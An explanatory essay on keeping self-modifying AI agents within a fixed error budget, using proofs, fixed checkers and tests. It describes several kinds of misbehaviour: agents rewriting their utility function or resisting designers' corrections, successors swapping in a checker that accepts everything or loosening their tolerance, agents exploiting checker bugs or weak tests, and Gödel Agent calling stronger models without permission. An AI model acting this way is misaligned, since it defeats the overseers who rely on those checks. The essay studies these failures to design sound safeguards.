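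They also explain why such a long chain might be possible. A program runs in the "almost perfectly deterministic environment of a computer chip", so people may be able to prove what an agent is trying to do and how it will rewrite itself, although they can't prove that its plans will succeed. A formal proof suits long chains because its main risks, such as a false axiom or a bug in the checker, are largely shared by all generations, so repeating the proof a million times does not multiply those risks by a million. Hardware faults can recur in each generation, but they are rare, and duplicate checks can make them rarer.

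Relying on testing adds a new risk with every generation. To show with 95 percent confidence that a successor fails less than once in 100 million uses, a tester needs about 300 million trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble the situations the successor will face, and a more capable successor is likely to face new ones.

Wu and colleagues answer part of this argument by showing that a long chain can rely on statistical evidence without being certain to accept a bad change eventually. But their tests measure average improvement, and they state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. A successor that almost certainly has a higher average score may still fail disastrously once in a million uses. Yudkowsky and colleagues have the stronger case where even one failure would be unacceptable.

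Another reply is that later generations can repair earlier mistakes, so the risks need not add up. The table for inherited data shows how much this can help, since the total error stays below 10⁻⁵ forever when L = 0.9. But repair requires a working error detector and a correct standard to compare against. If the error is in the detector itself, or in the agent's record of its goals, later generations may preserve it or make it worse. Keeping the original specification unchanged and outside the successor's control protects the record of goals, but not the detector.

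### Better parts and a worse whole

Proofs about self-modification face another objection. An agent may be able to prove that a new memory system or arithmetic routine is correct in isolation, but it doesn't follow that the whole agent will work better with it, especially in an environment that nobody can fully predict.

The Patriot battery's new time-conversion routine was more accurate than the old one, but using both in the same subtraction made the system worse.

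Monotonicity offers some protection when the new part is an exact refinement of the old one, but only for properties in the specification. If the specification doesn't cover memory use, for example, a faster planning routine might use so much memory that another part of the agent stops.

Approximate replacements have less protection, because a tiny change in one part can change the result of an unstable test elsewhere. Each εₖ in the sum must therefore bound the change in the whole program's output, and adding up the tolerances of the replaced parts is not enough.

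Work on current AI agents has not solved this problem. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes an agent that can change a small component attached to a fixed AI model, along with some of the surrounding software. It accepts a change only with a statistical certificate, which counts against a fixed error budget. The guarantees for the separate statistical methods come from earlier work, but, as Wu and colleagues point out, Sengupta leaves open whether the combination is safe when the agent's own changes alter the data it learns from. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), which also covers agents that rewrite the software around a fixed model, lists checking the behaviour of the combined system as an open problem. It adds that undoing a change reverses only the effects the recovery system was designed to cover.

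The objection is strongest against claims that each successor is an improvement. A claim such as "the drone never leaves its permitted area" can withstand it if every proof covers the complete system, not just the part that changed. Such a proof needs a model of the drone, its sensors and the wind, and each part of the model adds range conditions that the next successor may not meet.

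## What do models of self-modifying agents say about small errors?

A chain of tolerances limits how far a given series of programs can drift. But an agent that designs its own successors also chooses the programs in the series, and its judgement may be slightly wrong. A few mathematical models describe that choice.

### An agent that makes no mistakes

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy, the rule that will choose the next action. Each step gives the agent a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later steps by a factor γ slightly below 1, so a utility of 1 received k steps from now counts as γᵏ today. The most any agent can get is therefore a utility of 1 at every step forever, which adds up to 1 + γ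 + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) after discounting.

Whether self-modification does harm depends on how the agent values the future. Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

- If it judges each future by the utility function it would have by then, it makes the change and no longer cares about winning.
- If it assumes that its present policy will stay in charge whatever it does, it is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident.
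- If it uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how the modified agent would play, it declines, because that agent would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the last kind of agent loses nothing by being able to modify itself. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to acts as well as the first would have. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal but picks a successor that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so picking this successor lowers the expected value of the current action. The current action is therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

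The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own actions can lead to, so a successor may still handle others badly. It also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on the modifications. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it.

### An agent that is almost optimal

No real program chooses perfectly in a complex environment. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, therefore studied agents whose choices have an expected value within ε of the best possible. They asked how much such an agent can have lost by step t, compared with putting its first policy back in charge at that point. Counting value from step t onwards, the expected loss is at most

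min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term of the bound follows from discounting, since a loss of δ at step t is worth γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent was within ε of optimal at the start, so γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, and dividing by γ^(t−1) gives δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

Discounting gives little weight to distant damage, so a small tolerance today allows a lot of damage later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of ε = 0.001, the agent can earn at most 100, and the bound on the damage doubles about every 69 steps.

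| Step | Largest expected loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 101 | 0.0027 |
| 501 | 0.15 |
| 1,001 | 23 |
| 1,147 | 100 |

An example from Tětek and colleagues shows that an agent can come close to this bound. At each step, action 1 earns a point and action 0 earns nothing, and each version of the agent hands over to the next. Versions 1 to 1,146 choose action 1, and all later versions choose action 0. Discounted to step 1, the lost points are worth 100 × 0.99¹¹⁴⁶, or about 0.000995, which is within the tolerance. From step 1,147 on, the agent loses every point it could still have earned.

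Version 1 would make acceptable choices in any situation, but by then it is no longer in charge. Version 2 has one fewer good step ahead of it, and its loss of about 0.001005 is already just outside the tolerance. Each version's loss is 1/0.99 times its predecessor's, so discounting has the same effect here as a magnification factor L of about 1.01 has on inherited data.

If ε is a thousand times smaller, at 10⁻⁶, total loss becomes possible only 687 steps later, at step 1,834 instead of 1,147. With heavier discounting it becomes possible sooner, at step 89 for γ = 0.9 and the original ε.

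### Errors in what the agent knows

Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. These agents can lose value too, but the bound on their loss does not grow with time.

| What is wrong | Bound on the loss | For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The utility of each step, by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| The probabilities of the next observation, by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 18 |

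The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overestimate the value of the plan it chooses and underestimate the value of the best one. The loss stays constant because, as Everitt and colleagues showed, an agent that chooses perfectly by its own estimates never picks a successor that is worse by those estimates. Every version therefore chooses the best plan according to the same slightly wrong estimates.

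The possible loss is no worse for the thousandth version than for the first, but it can still be large. Suppose the designers want γ = 0.999 but the agent uses 0.99. The agent would rather earn a point per step for 69 steps and nothing afterwards than earn nothing for 69 steps and a point per step forever after. With γ = 0.99, the first plan is worth 50.02 and the second 49.98. With the designers' γ, they are worth about 67 and 933, so the agent gives up most of the available value.

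The imperfect chooser has the better guarantee until step 529, when its bound rises above the 0.2 bound for the agent with the wrong utility function.

### How worrying is the worst case?

The exponential bound describes what the tolerance permits, not what an agent is likely to do. Nothing in the example makes the agent favour its bad successors, and Tětek and colleagues state that not every such agent will perform so poorly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it. In the example, an operator could end the loss by restoring version 1 at step 1,147.

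The bound is also an average over all possible outcomes, so a single run can go wrong much sooner. In a variant of one of their examples, an observation with probability 1 in 100,000 turns the agent into one that earns nothing from step 2 onwards. The agent loses 99 points if this happens, but the expected loss is only 0.00099, so the first choice is still within the tolerance.

Whether the late losses matter depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care that much less about the future, they have lost at most ε by their own standards. If they added γ only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, the loss at step 1,147 matters at its full, undiscounted size. In slides from 2021, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask for alternatives. Over a fixed number of steps without discounting, the same two-line proof would give a bound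 of ε at every step, because a later loss would count in full when measured from the first step.

A time limit on tests can similarly hide damage. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of updates that can do this. For example, an agent has 100 tasks, and an error-free test counts only the tasks it solves in time. At first the agent solves all 100, but too slowly to score. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After 50 updates, all of which pass the test, its score has risen from 0 to 50, but it can solve only 50 of the tasks.

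### Trust between expected-utility agents

Demski and colleagues instead ask when an agent has no reason to modify itself. Their agents reason with probabilities, which avoids the Löbian obstacle. An agent's policy is a table that lists an action for every possible observation. The agent fills in one entry at a time, choosing the action with the highest expected utility as judged before it has observed anything. This rule is called updateless decision theory 1.0.

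Some actions are self-modifications, which force a particular entry elsewhere in the table. For example, a robot might solder its circuits today so that it has to turn left at a junction tomorrow. Demski and colleagues prove that no such action has a higher expected utility than the best ordinary action, under five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each modification changes exactly one entry and cannot force a further modification.
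- Fairness: soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder today and then turning left tomorrow.
- Faith in the later choice: if the agent knows only that tomorrow's action will be part of the best combination, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew which action that was.
- Coordination: the agent is certain that the best action for tomorrow, considered alone, is also the one that belongs to the best combination.
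- Knowledge of its own procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by this rule.

The proof follows the same order. Fairness implies that soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder and then turning left, which is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and any action tomorrow. The faith assumption implies that the agent expects at least as much if it picks the best action today and leaves tomorrow's choice open. The last two assumptions imply that an ordinary action already leaves that choice open.

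An agent can fail to coordinate with itself in simple cases. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other press to be red, it will press red both times. It would gain from a modification that forces the other press to be green, so it has a reason to modify itself.

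Demski and colleagues consider the faith assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Limiting each modification to one entry is also a severe restriction, since replacing a whole program changes almost the entire table.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 follow-up on the website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student, weakens the faith assumption by letting the value of leaving tomorrow's choice open fall short of what the assumption requires by up to ε. A self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the proof uses the assumption only once and no later step magnifies the error. Errors in the coordination and self-knowledge assumptions add to this bound. If the three errors are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.0005, a self-modification can look better by at most 0.0035.

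The follow-up also proves, under further assumptions, that the average temptation tends to zero as the agent learns. One version requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, but less and less often. Because of fairness, the agent can learn the value of a modification by trying the equivalent ordinary actions, without making an irreversible change.

An average can tend to zero while individual errors stay large. If the agent made a serious mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million. The share of bad rounds would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but the mistakes would never stop, and a bad replacement may be permanent.

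### Why one error grows and the other does not

The exponential result from Tětek and colleagues measures how much value the agent has lost by step t, counted from step t. The additive result measures how much higher the agent can rate a modification than the best ordinary action in a single decision.

Both kinds of bound can hold for the same agent. In the example with γ = 0.99, the first version estimates that the whole chain of successors will lose less than 0.001 in value, even though the chain ends in total loss. A bound on the current agent's incentive to modify itself therefore does not bound the value of its thousandth successor. A small incentive also does not guarantee that the agent stays as it is, because it may still modify itself when its options are tied.

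### Where rounding fits in

None of these papers analyses rounding, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues does not cover an agent that rounds its value estimates, because rounding can make the agent choose a slightly worse option. If every estimate is within η of the true value, the option with the highest estimate can be up to 2η worse than the best one. The agent is then an imperfect chooser with ε = 2η, and the exponential bound applies.

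Rounding the utilities is less serious. If the agent rounds the utility of each step to the nearest double-precision number and otherwise calculates exactly, it chooses optimally for a slightly wrong utility function. The error per step is at most 2⁻⁵⁴, so for γ = 0.99 the loss never exceeds about 10⁻¹⁴.

Rounded totals are different, as a comparison of two plans shows. Let γ be 0.99 again. Plan A earns a point at every step forever and is worth 100. Plan B earns a point at each of the next 3,700 steps and nothing afterwards, so it is worth about 7.08 × 10⁻¹⁵ less. Double-precision numbers just below 100 are about 1.42 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so plan B also comes out as exactly 100, even if the agent rounds only once, at the end. The agent may then choose B because the plans appear tied. In bfloat16, plan B would tie with A after earning points for only 597 steps.

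One step later, plan B has 3,699 good steps left. The difference is now just over half the gap between machine numbers, so B rounds to a number below 100 and the agent prefers A. No fixed utility function could produce this switch, because both plans earned the same in the step between. An agent that repeats the comparison can therefore still go back to plan A. But if it has already installed a successor that follows plan B without comparing plans again, the points will stop after 3,700 steps.

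In the tiling model, rounding affects two of the assumptions. A later choice based on rounded estimates may be up to 2η worse than the best one, which contributes to the gap in the faith assumption. Rounding can also make the agent pick a different action from the one its rule prescribes. The follow-up measures this second error by the probability of a wrong pick, regardless of how much value the pick loses. When two options are nearly tied, the comparison is an unstable test, so a wrong pick may be quite likely even though it loses almost no value. The bound can then be far larger than the real loss.

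More experience would not remove these errors, because the agent's number format limits how accurate its estimates can be. The agent is guaranteed to pick the best option only when that option is better than every other by more than 2η.

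## Can a fixed checker keep every successor within its error budget?

One design lets successors change freely as long as each one passes a small, fixed checker. The checker requires a proof that the successor meets the original tolerant specification, with its function f, tolerance ε and set of inputs D, so errors don't add up over generations. The design works only if the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a false proof, and if several other things also stay fixed.

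### Code that brings its own proof

The idea comes from operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to let an operating system's kernel run programs from untrusted sources without monitoring every step. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), describes the method in detail:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations a program may perform and their preconditions, and what must be true when the host calls the program and when the program returns.
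2. A fixed procedure turns the program's machine code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The program's author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The host computes the formula again, checks the proof, and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

Checking the proof is easy, even though finding it may be hard. A plain implementation of Necula's proof checker takes a couple of pages of code. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The program's author can make the proof easier by adding run-time checks, such as a test that an array index is in range.

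A proof of this kind covers only the properties in its policy. Necula's main example is an assembly routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy covers types and memory access, and it treats the sum of any two integers as an integer. Necula deliberately leaves out overflow, so a routine whose total wraps round to a negative number still has a valid proof. To enforce an error budget, the policy would have to include range preconditions and a bound on the distance between the program's output and f(x). The checker could stay as small, but the proofs would be much longer.

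### A system that checks changes to itself

Amin applies the same division of labour to a system that modifies itself. The system has a gate, which should be small and mechanical, and a proposer, which can be a person, a language model or a search program. The proposer submits each change with the evidence the gate requires.

In Amin's example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the evidence is a proof that Lean's kernel checks. The policy requires every change to be a conservative extension, which adds new behaviour without altering the old. The gate accepts a change that lets a program apply a number as if it were a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no proof of conservative extension exists.

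This policy would be too strict for a numerical agent. Like exact refinement, it would reject a more accurate square root, so the gate would need a tolerant specification instead.

Amin also allows changes to the gate's own policy if they pass another gate one level up. This is risky for an error budget, because a successor could get approval to raise ε from 0.001 to 1 and lose the original guarantee without breaking any rule. The highest gate therefore needs a policy that no successor can change, such as "ε may only become smaller".

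### Checking the answers instead of the program

A checker can also ignore the successor's code and examine each answer. Suppose a successor returns y as the square root of x, with a tolerance of ε. If y is at least ε, the answer is good enough exactly when

(y − ε)² ≤ x ≤ (y + ε)².

For x = 2, y = 1.4142 and ε = 0.0001, (y − ε)² is about 1.99968 and (y + ε)² is about 2.00024. Because x lies between them, the checker accepts y regardless of how the successor found it.

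Kohlen and colleagues discuss this alternative, called certification, for their interval iteration algorithm, which computes the probability of reaching a target. An unverified program would compute lower and upper bounds on this probability, and a verified certifier would check them. Programmers could then improve the program without redoing any proofs, and the certifier should be easier to verify than the algorithm.

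The certifier would run one more pass of the algorithm on the claimed bounds and check that no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises. Take the earlier example, in which each pass replaces v with 0.5 + 0.3v and the true answer is about 0.7143. If the program returns bounds of 0.71 and 0.72, one more pass gives 0.713 and 0.716, so the certifier accepts them. If it returns 0.72 and 0.75, the lower bound falls to 0.716 and the certifier rejects them. The certifier must round in the direction that makes acceptance harder, so it rounds new lower bounds down and new upper bounds up.

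Passing this test shows only that some fixed point, a value that another pass would leave unchanged, lies between the bounds, but that fixed point may be the wrong one. Suppose an agent wants to maximise its chance of reaching the target. It can wait, which leaves it where it is, or make an attempt that succeeds half the time and otherwise fails for good. The best probability it can achieve is 0.5. But each pass replaces the current estimate with the larger of that estimate and 0.5, so every number from 0.5 to 1 is a fixed point. The false bounds 0.8 and 0.9 therefore pass the test. Interval iteration would return 0.5 and 1, which are correct but uninformative bounds.

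The certifier therefore needs the bounds for every state, the complete model, and a certificate that preprocessing has removed such loops. Kohlen and colleagues warn that reading the complete model may limit the speed of certification.

Certification also has to happen on every run, whereas Necula's host checks a proof once. When certification fails, the system has no answer and needs a fallback, such as the previous version of the program. That is acceptable for an overnight calculation but may not be for a drone in flight.

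The same approach can control actions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes an AI agent whose task is to delete a user's drafts older than 30 days. Every file operation has a formal precondition, and a small audited program makes the final decision on whether the operation runs.

### What has to stay fixed

A valid proof is worth little if the successor can choose what it has to prove.

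| Must stay fixed | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The specification f and the tolerance ε | The successor measures its error against its own output, so the error is always 0 |
| The set of inputs D | The successor proves the bound for easy inputs only; if D is empty, there is nothing to prove |
| The number format in the proof | The successor proves a bound for double precision and then runs in bfloat16 |
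| The hardware model | The proof uses a false axiom, such as "addition never rounds" |
| The checker's code and logic | The successor installs a checker that accepts everything |

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a safety criterion that adapts to whatever the system does would certify anything. Each successor needs a new proof, but the criterion has to stay the same.

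Some current agents enforce part of this table. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits the software around it. Its grading code runs in a separate sandbox, and the system rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file.

### New chips and shorter numbers

A successor may have good reason to change the number format, since shorter numbers save time and memory. If the checker's hardware model already covers the new format, the checker can stay unchanged, and the successor only needs a new proof of the same error bound.

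The checker will reject some switches to lower precision. For example, a program might compute a dot product of 1,000 terms with an error tolerance of 0.001 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. The standard error bound lets the checker accept a move from double to single precision. In half precision, that bound is 0.95 times the same sum, so the program needs a better algorithm. Adding the products in pairs lowers the bound to about 0.0054 times the sum, which still exceeds the tolerance.

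With directed rounding, a proof can still hold after a switch to lower precision while the bounds become too wide to be useful. The framework of Kohlen and colleagues works for any precision, so a bfloat16 version of interval iteration would still return true bounds. But bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. Unless a true probability in that range is exactly one of those numbers, its two bounds differ by at least that much, so the iteration cannot meet a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

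A new chip is a bigger problem if the hardware model doesn't describe it. Necula's soundness theorem is about a model of one processor, the DEC Alpha. Kohlen and colleagues rely on AVX512 instructions for directed rounding, and their lemmas don't apply to a chip that lacks them. Someone has to add a new model to the checker. No proof can show that the model matches the physical chip, so the evidence has to come from tests and the manufacturer's own verification. An agent should not be able to approve the new model alone, because with one false axiom it could prove any error bound. In the meantime, the checker can keep running on the old machine while it checks proofs about the new one, so faults in the new chip can't affect its results.

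### The undecidability objection

No checker can get every case right. Moser and colleagues prove this with a program that does the opposite of what the checker expects. Suppose the current program outputs 0 on some input, and a successor counts as better if it stops and outputs 1. For any checker that always reaches a verdict, there is a candidate q that works as follows:

1. Run the checker on q.
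2. If the checker accepts q, output 0.
3. If the checker rejects q, output 1.

If the checker accepts q, then q is no better than the current program, and if it rejects q, then q is better, so the verdict is wrong either way. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program like q, which refers to its own code, can be written.

The argument works for any criterion that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs meet it and others don't. "Within ε of f(x) for every x in D" is such a criterion. Moser and colleagues also rule out several ways of avoiding the problem:

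- A checker that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict.
- Keeping the checker's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists.
- Asking only for one good successor from a list doesn't help, because the program that produces the list can include a candidate like q.

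Gumbau Mezquita extends the objection from single programs to chains of them. Under certain assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every safe program whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. A more capable AI supervisor would not solve this, because it would need a supervisor of its own.

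### A checker that rejects too much

An error budget requires only that the checker never accept a bad successor. The checker can reject good ones, because doing so uses up none of the budget. A checker that rejects everything meets this requirement, and a proof checker meets it while still accepting some successors.

Moser and colleagues point out that any such checker misses infinitely many genuine improvements. A program can list everything that has a valid proof, but no program can list every genuine improvement, because that would sometimes require determining that another program never stops.

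This is less damaging than it sounds, because the agent needs only one good successor at a time and can write it with the proof in mind. NASA's researchers did this when they rewrote the aircraft-position formulas to remove most of the rounding. The candidate q is no loss, since it behaves well only if the checker rejects it. The more serious loss is useful programs whose error is small but hard to bound, such as those with long loops. The theorem doesn't establish how many of these an agent would have to give up.

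Gumbau Mezquita's theorem also doesn't apply to a system with a sound checker, because it assumes there is at least one safe program whose next modification would make it unsafe. No such program exists if the system installs a successor only after checking a valid proof of its safety, and otherwise keeps the current version. The conclusion about systems that have stopped changing is too strong, because a question that is undecidable for programs in general can still have a provable answer for a particular one. Milawa replaced its proof checker ten times, each time with one that behaved differently, and a single theorem covers all the versions.

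Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted modifications avoids the theorem, but considers the lost freedom a drawback. The paper also warns that a successor runs without a guarantee if it starts work before the check has finished, a warning that applies to any checker.

### A checker with a time limit

The other reply is that real systems have limits. If each candidate gets at most T steps and there are only finitely many candidates, the checker can run them all and compare the results. Moser and colleagues prove that this search always finishes and finds an improvement if there is one, as measured by what the programs do within T steps. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the checker, which takes more than T steps.

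The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the time limit. In Moser and colleagues' example with 100 tasks, every update improved the timed score, but the agent lost the ability to solve half the tasks. They suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. The problem largely disappears for a controller with a deadline if T is that deadline, because a late answer is a failure anyway.

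The number of inputs is a greater obstacle. A dot product of 1,000 terms takes 2,000 numbers, or 128,000 bits in double precision, so there are 2¹²⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Checking them all is decidable, but no computer will ever finish. A proof can cover every input without running the program on any of them. A time limit therefore answers the theoretical objection, but an agent with too many possible inputs to check individually still needs proofs.

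### Agents that pass tests instead

Most self-modifying agents today don't use proofs. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, built from a language model, that could rewrite its own running code, including the part that decides how to improve. On multilingual mathematics problems, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28.0 percent with a standard prompt to 64.2 percent. Without restrictions it reached 90.6 percent, mainly because it began to call stronger models such as GPT-4o. A checker with a fixed list of permitted resources would have rejected that change.

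Yin and colleagues also ran the process 100 times. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of the runs, and 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it needed for further improvement.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with coding benchmarks. The system keeps an archive of agents. In each of 80 rounds, it picks one agent, lets it modify its own code, and tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

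The improvement is real, because it carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 percent. But the scores are noisy. A score of 50 percent on 200 tasks, the most that any SWE-bench agent was tested on during the search, has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate the agent's true performance. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

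Zhang and colleagues gave up proofs because most changes cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. A new testing tool, for instance, may help in one setting and confuse the agent in another. This is a good argument against requiring a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, but an error budget requires only that the successor stay within a tolerance. It would even allow the temporary setbacks that Zhang and colleagues found useful. Their archive keeps lower-scoring agents, and the best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents.

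A coding agent poses a harder problem because nobody can write down a formula f for the right response to every software problem, so there is nothing to measure ε from. Proofs could still cover parts of the agent, such as its arithmetic routines and its access to files, but its overall skill has to be tested. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out a property such as safety, the agents could get worse in that respect over successive generations.

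### Proofs written by AI

The strongest practical argument against proofs used to be the work they required, since projects such as Milawa took people years. By 2026, AI agents were doing much of that work, and a successor's proof could build on the error bounds in their library VSCL. Amin's proposal depends on this change. Language models can write the modification and its proof, and only the kernel that checks them needs to be trusted.

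If proofs took less work to produce, the checker should also be able to accept more successors, because an AI system could keep tightening a loose error bound until it fits the budget.

The same skill makes bugs in the checker a greater risk. The bugs that let Lean accept false proofs in 2026 required deliberately constructed input, and an agent that writes its own proofs could produce such input. A second, independently written checker therefore matters more here than for a mathematician who is trying to avoid mistakes.

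AI-written proofs do not determine what the checker should require. A fixed checker states the theorem itself, so an agent can't switch to an idealised number format that never overflows, as Claude once did. But a perfect proof doesn't help if that statement is wrong. *Infinity Machine* reports that two of the tests its operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them, even though the agent could not edit the grading code. An AI system can draft a specification too, but people still have to decide which inputs D must include and how large an error they can accept.
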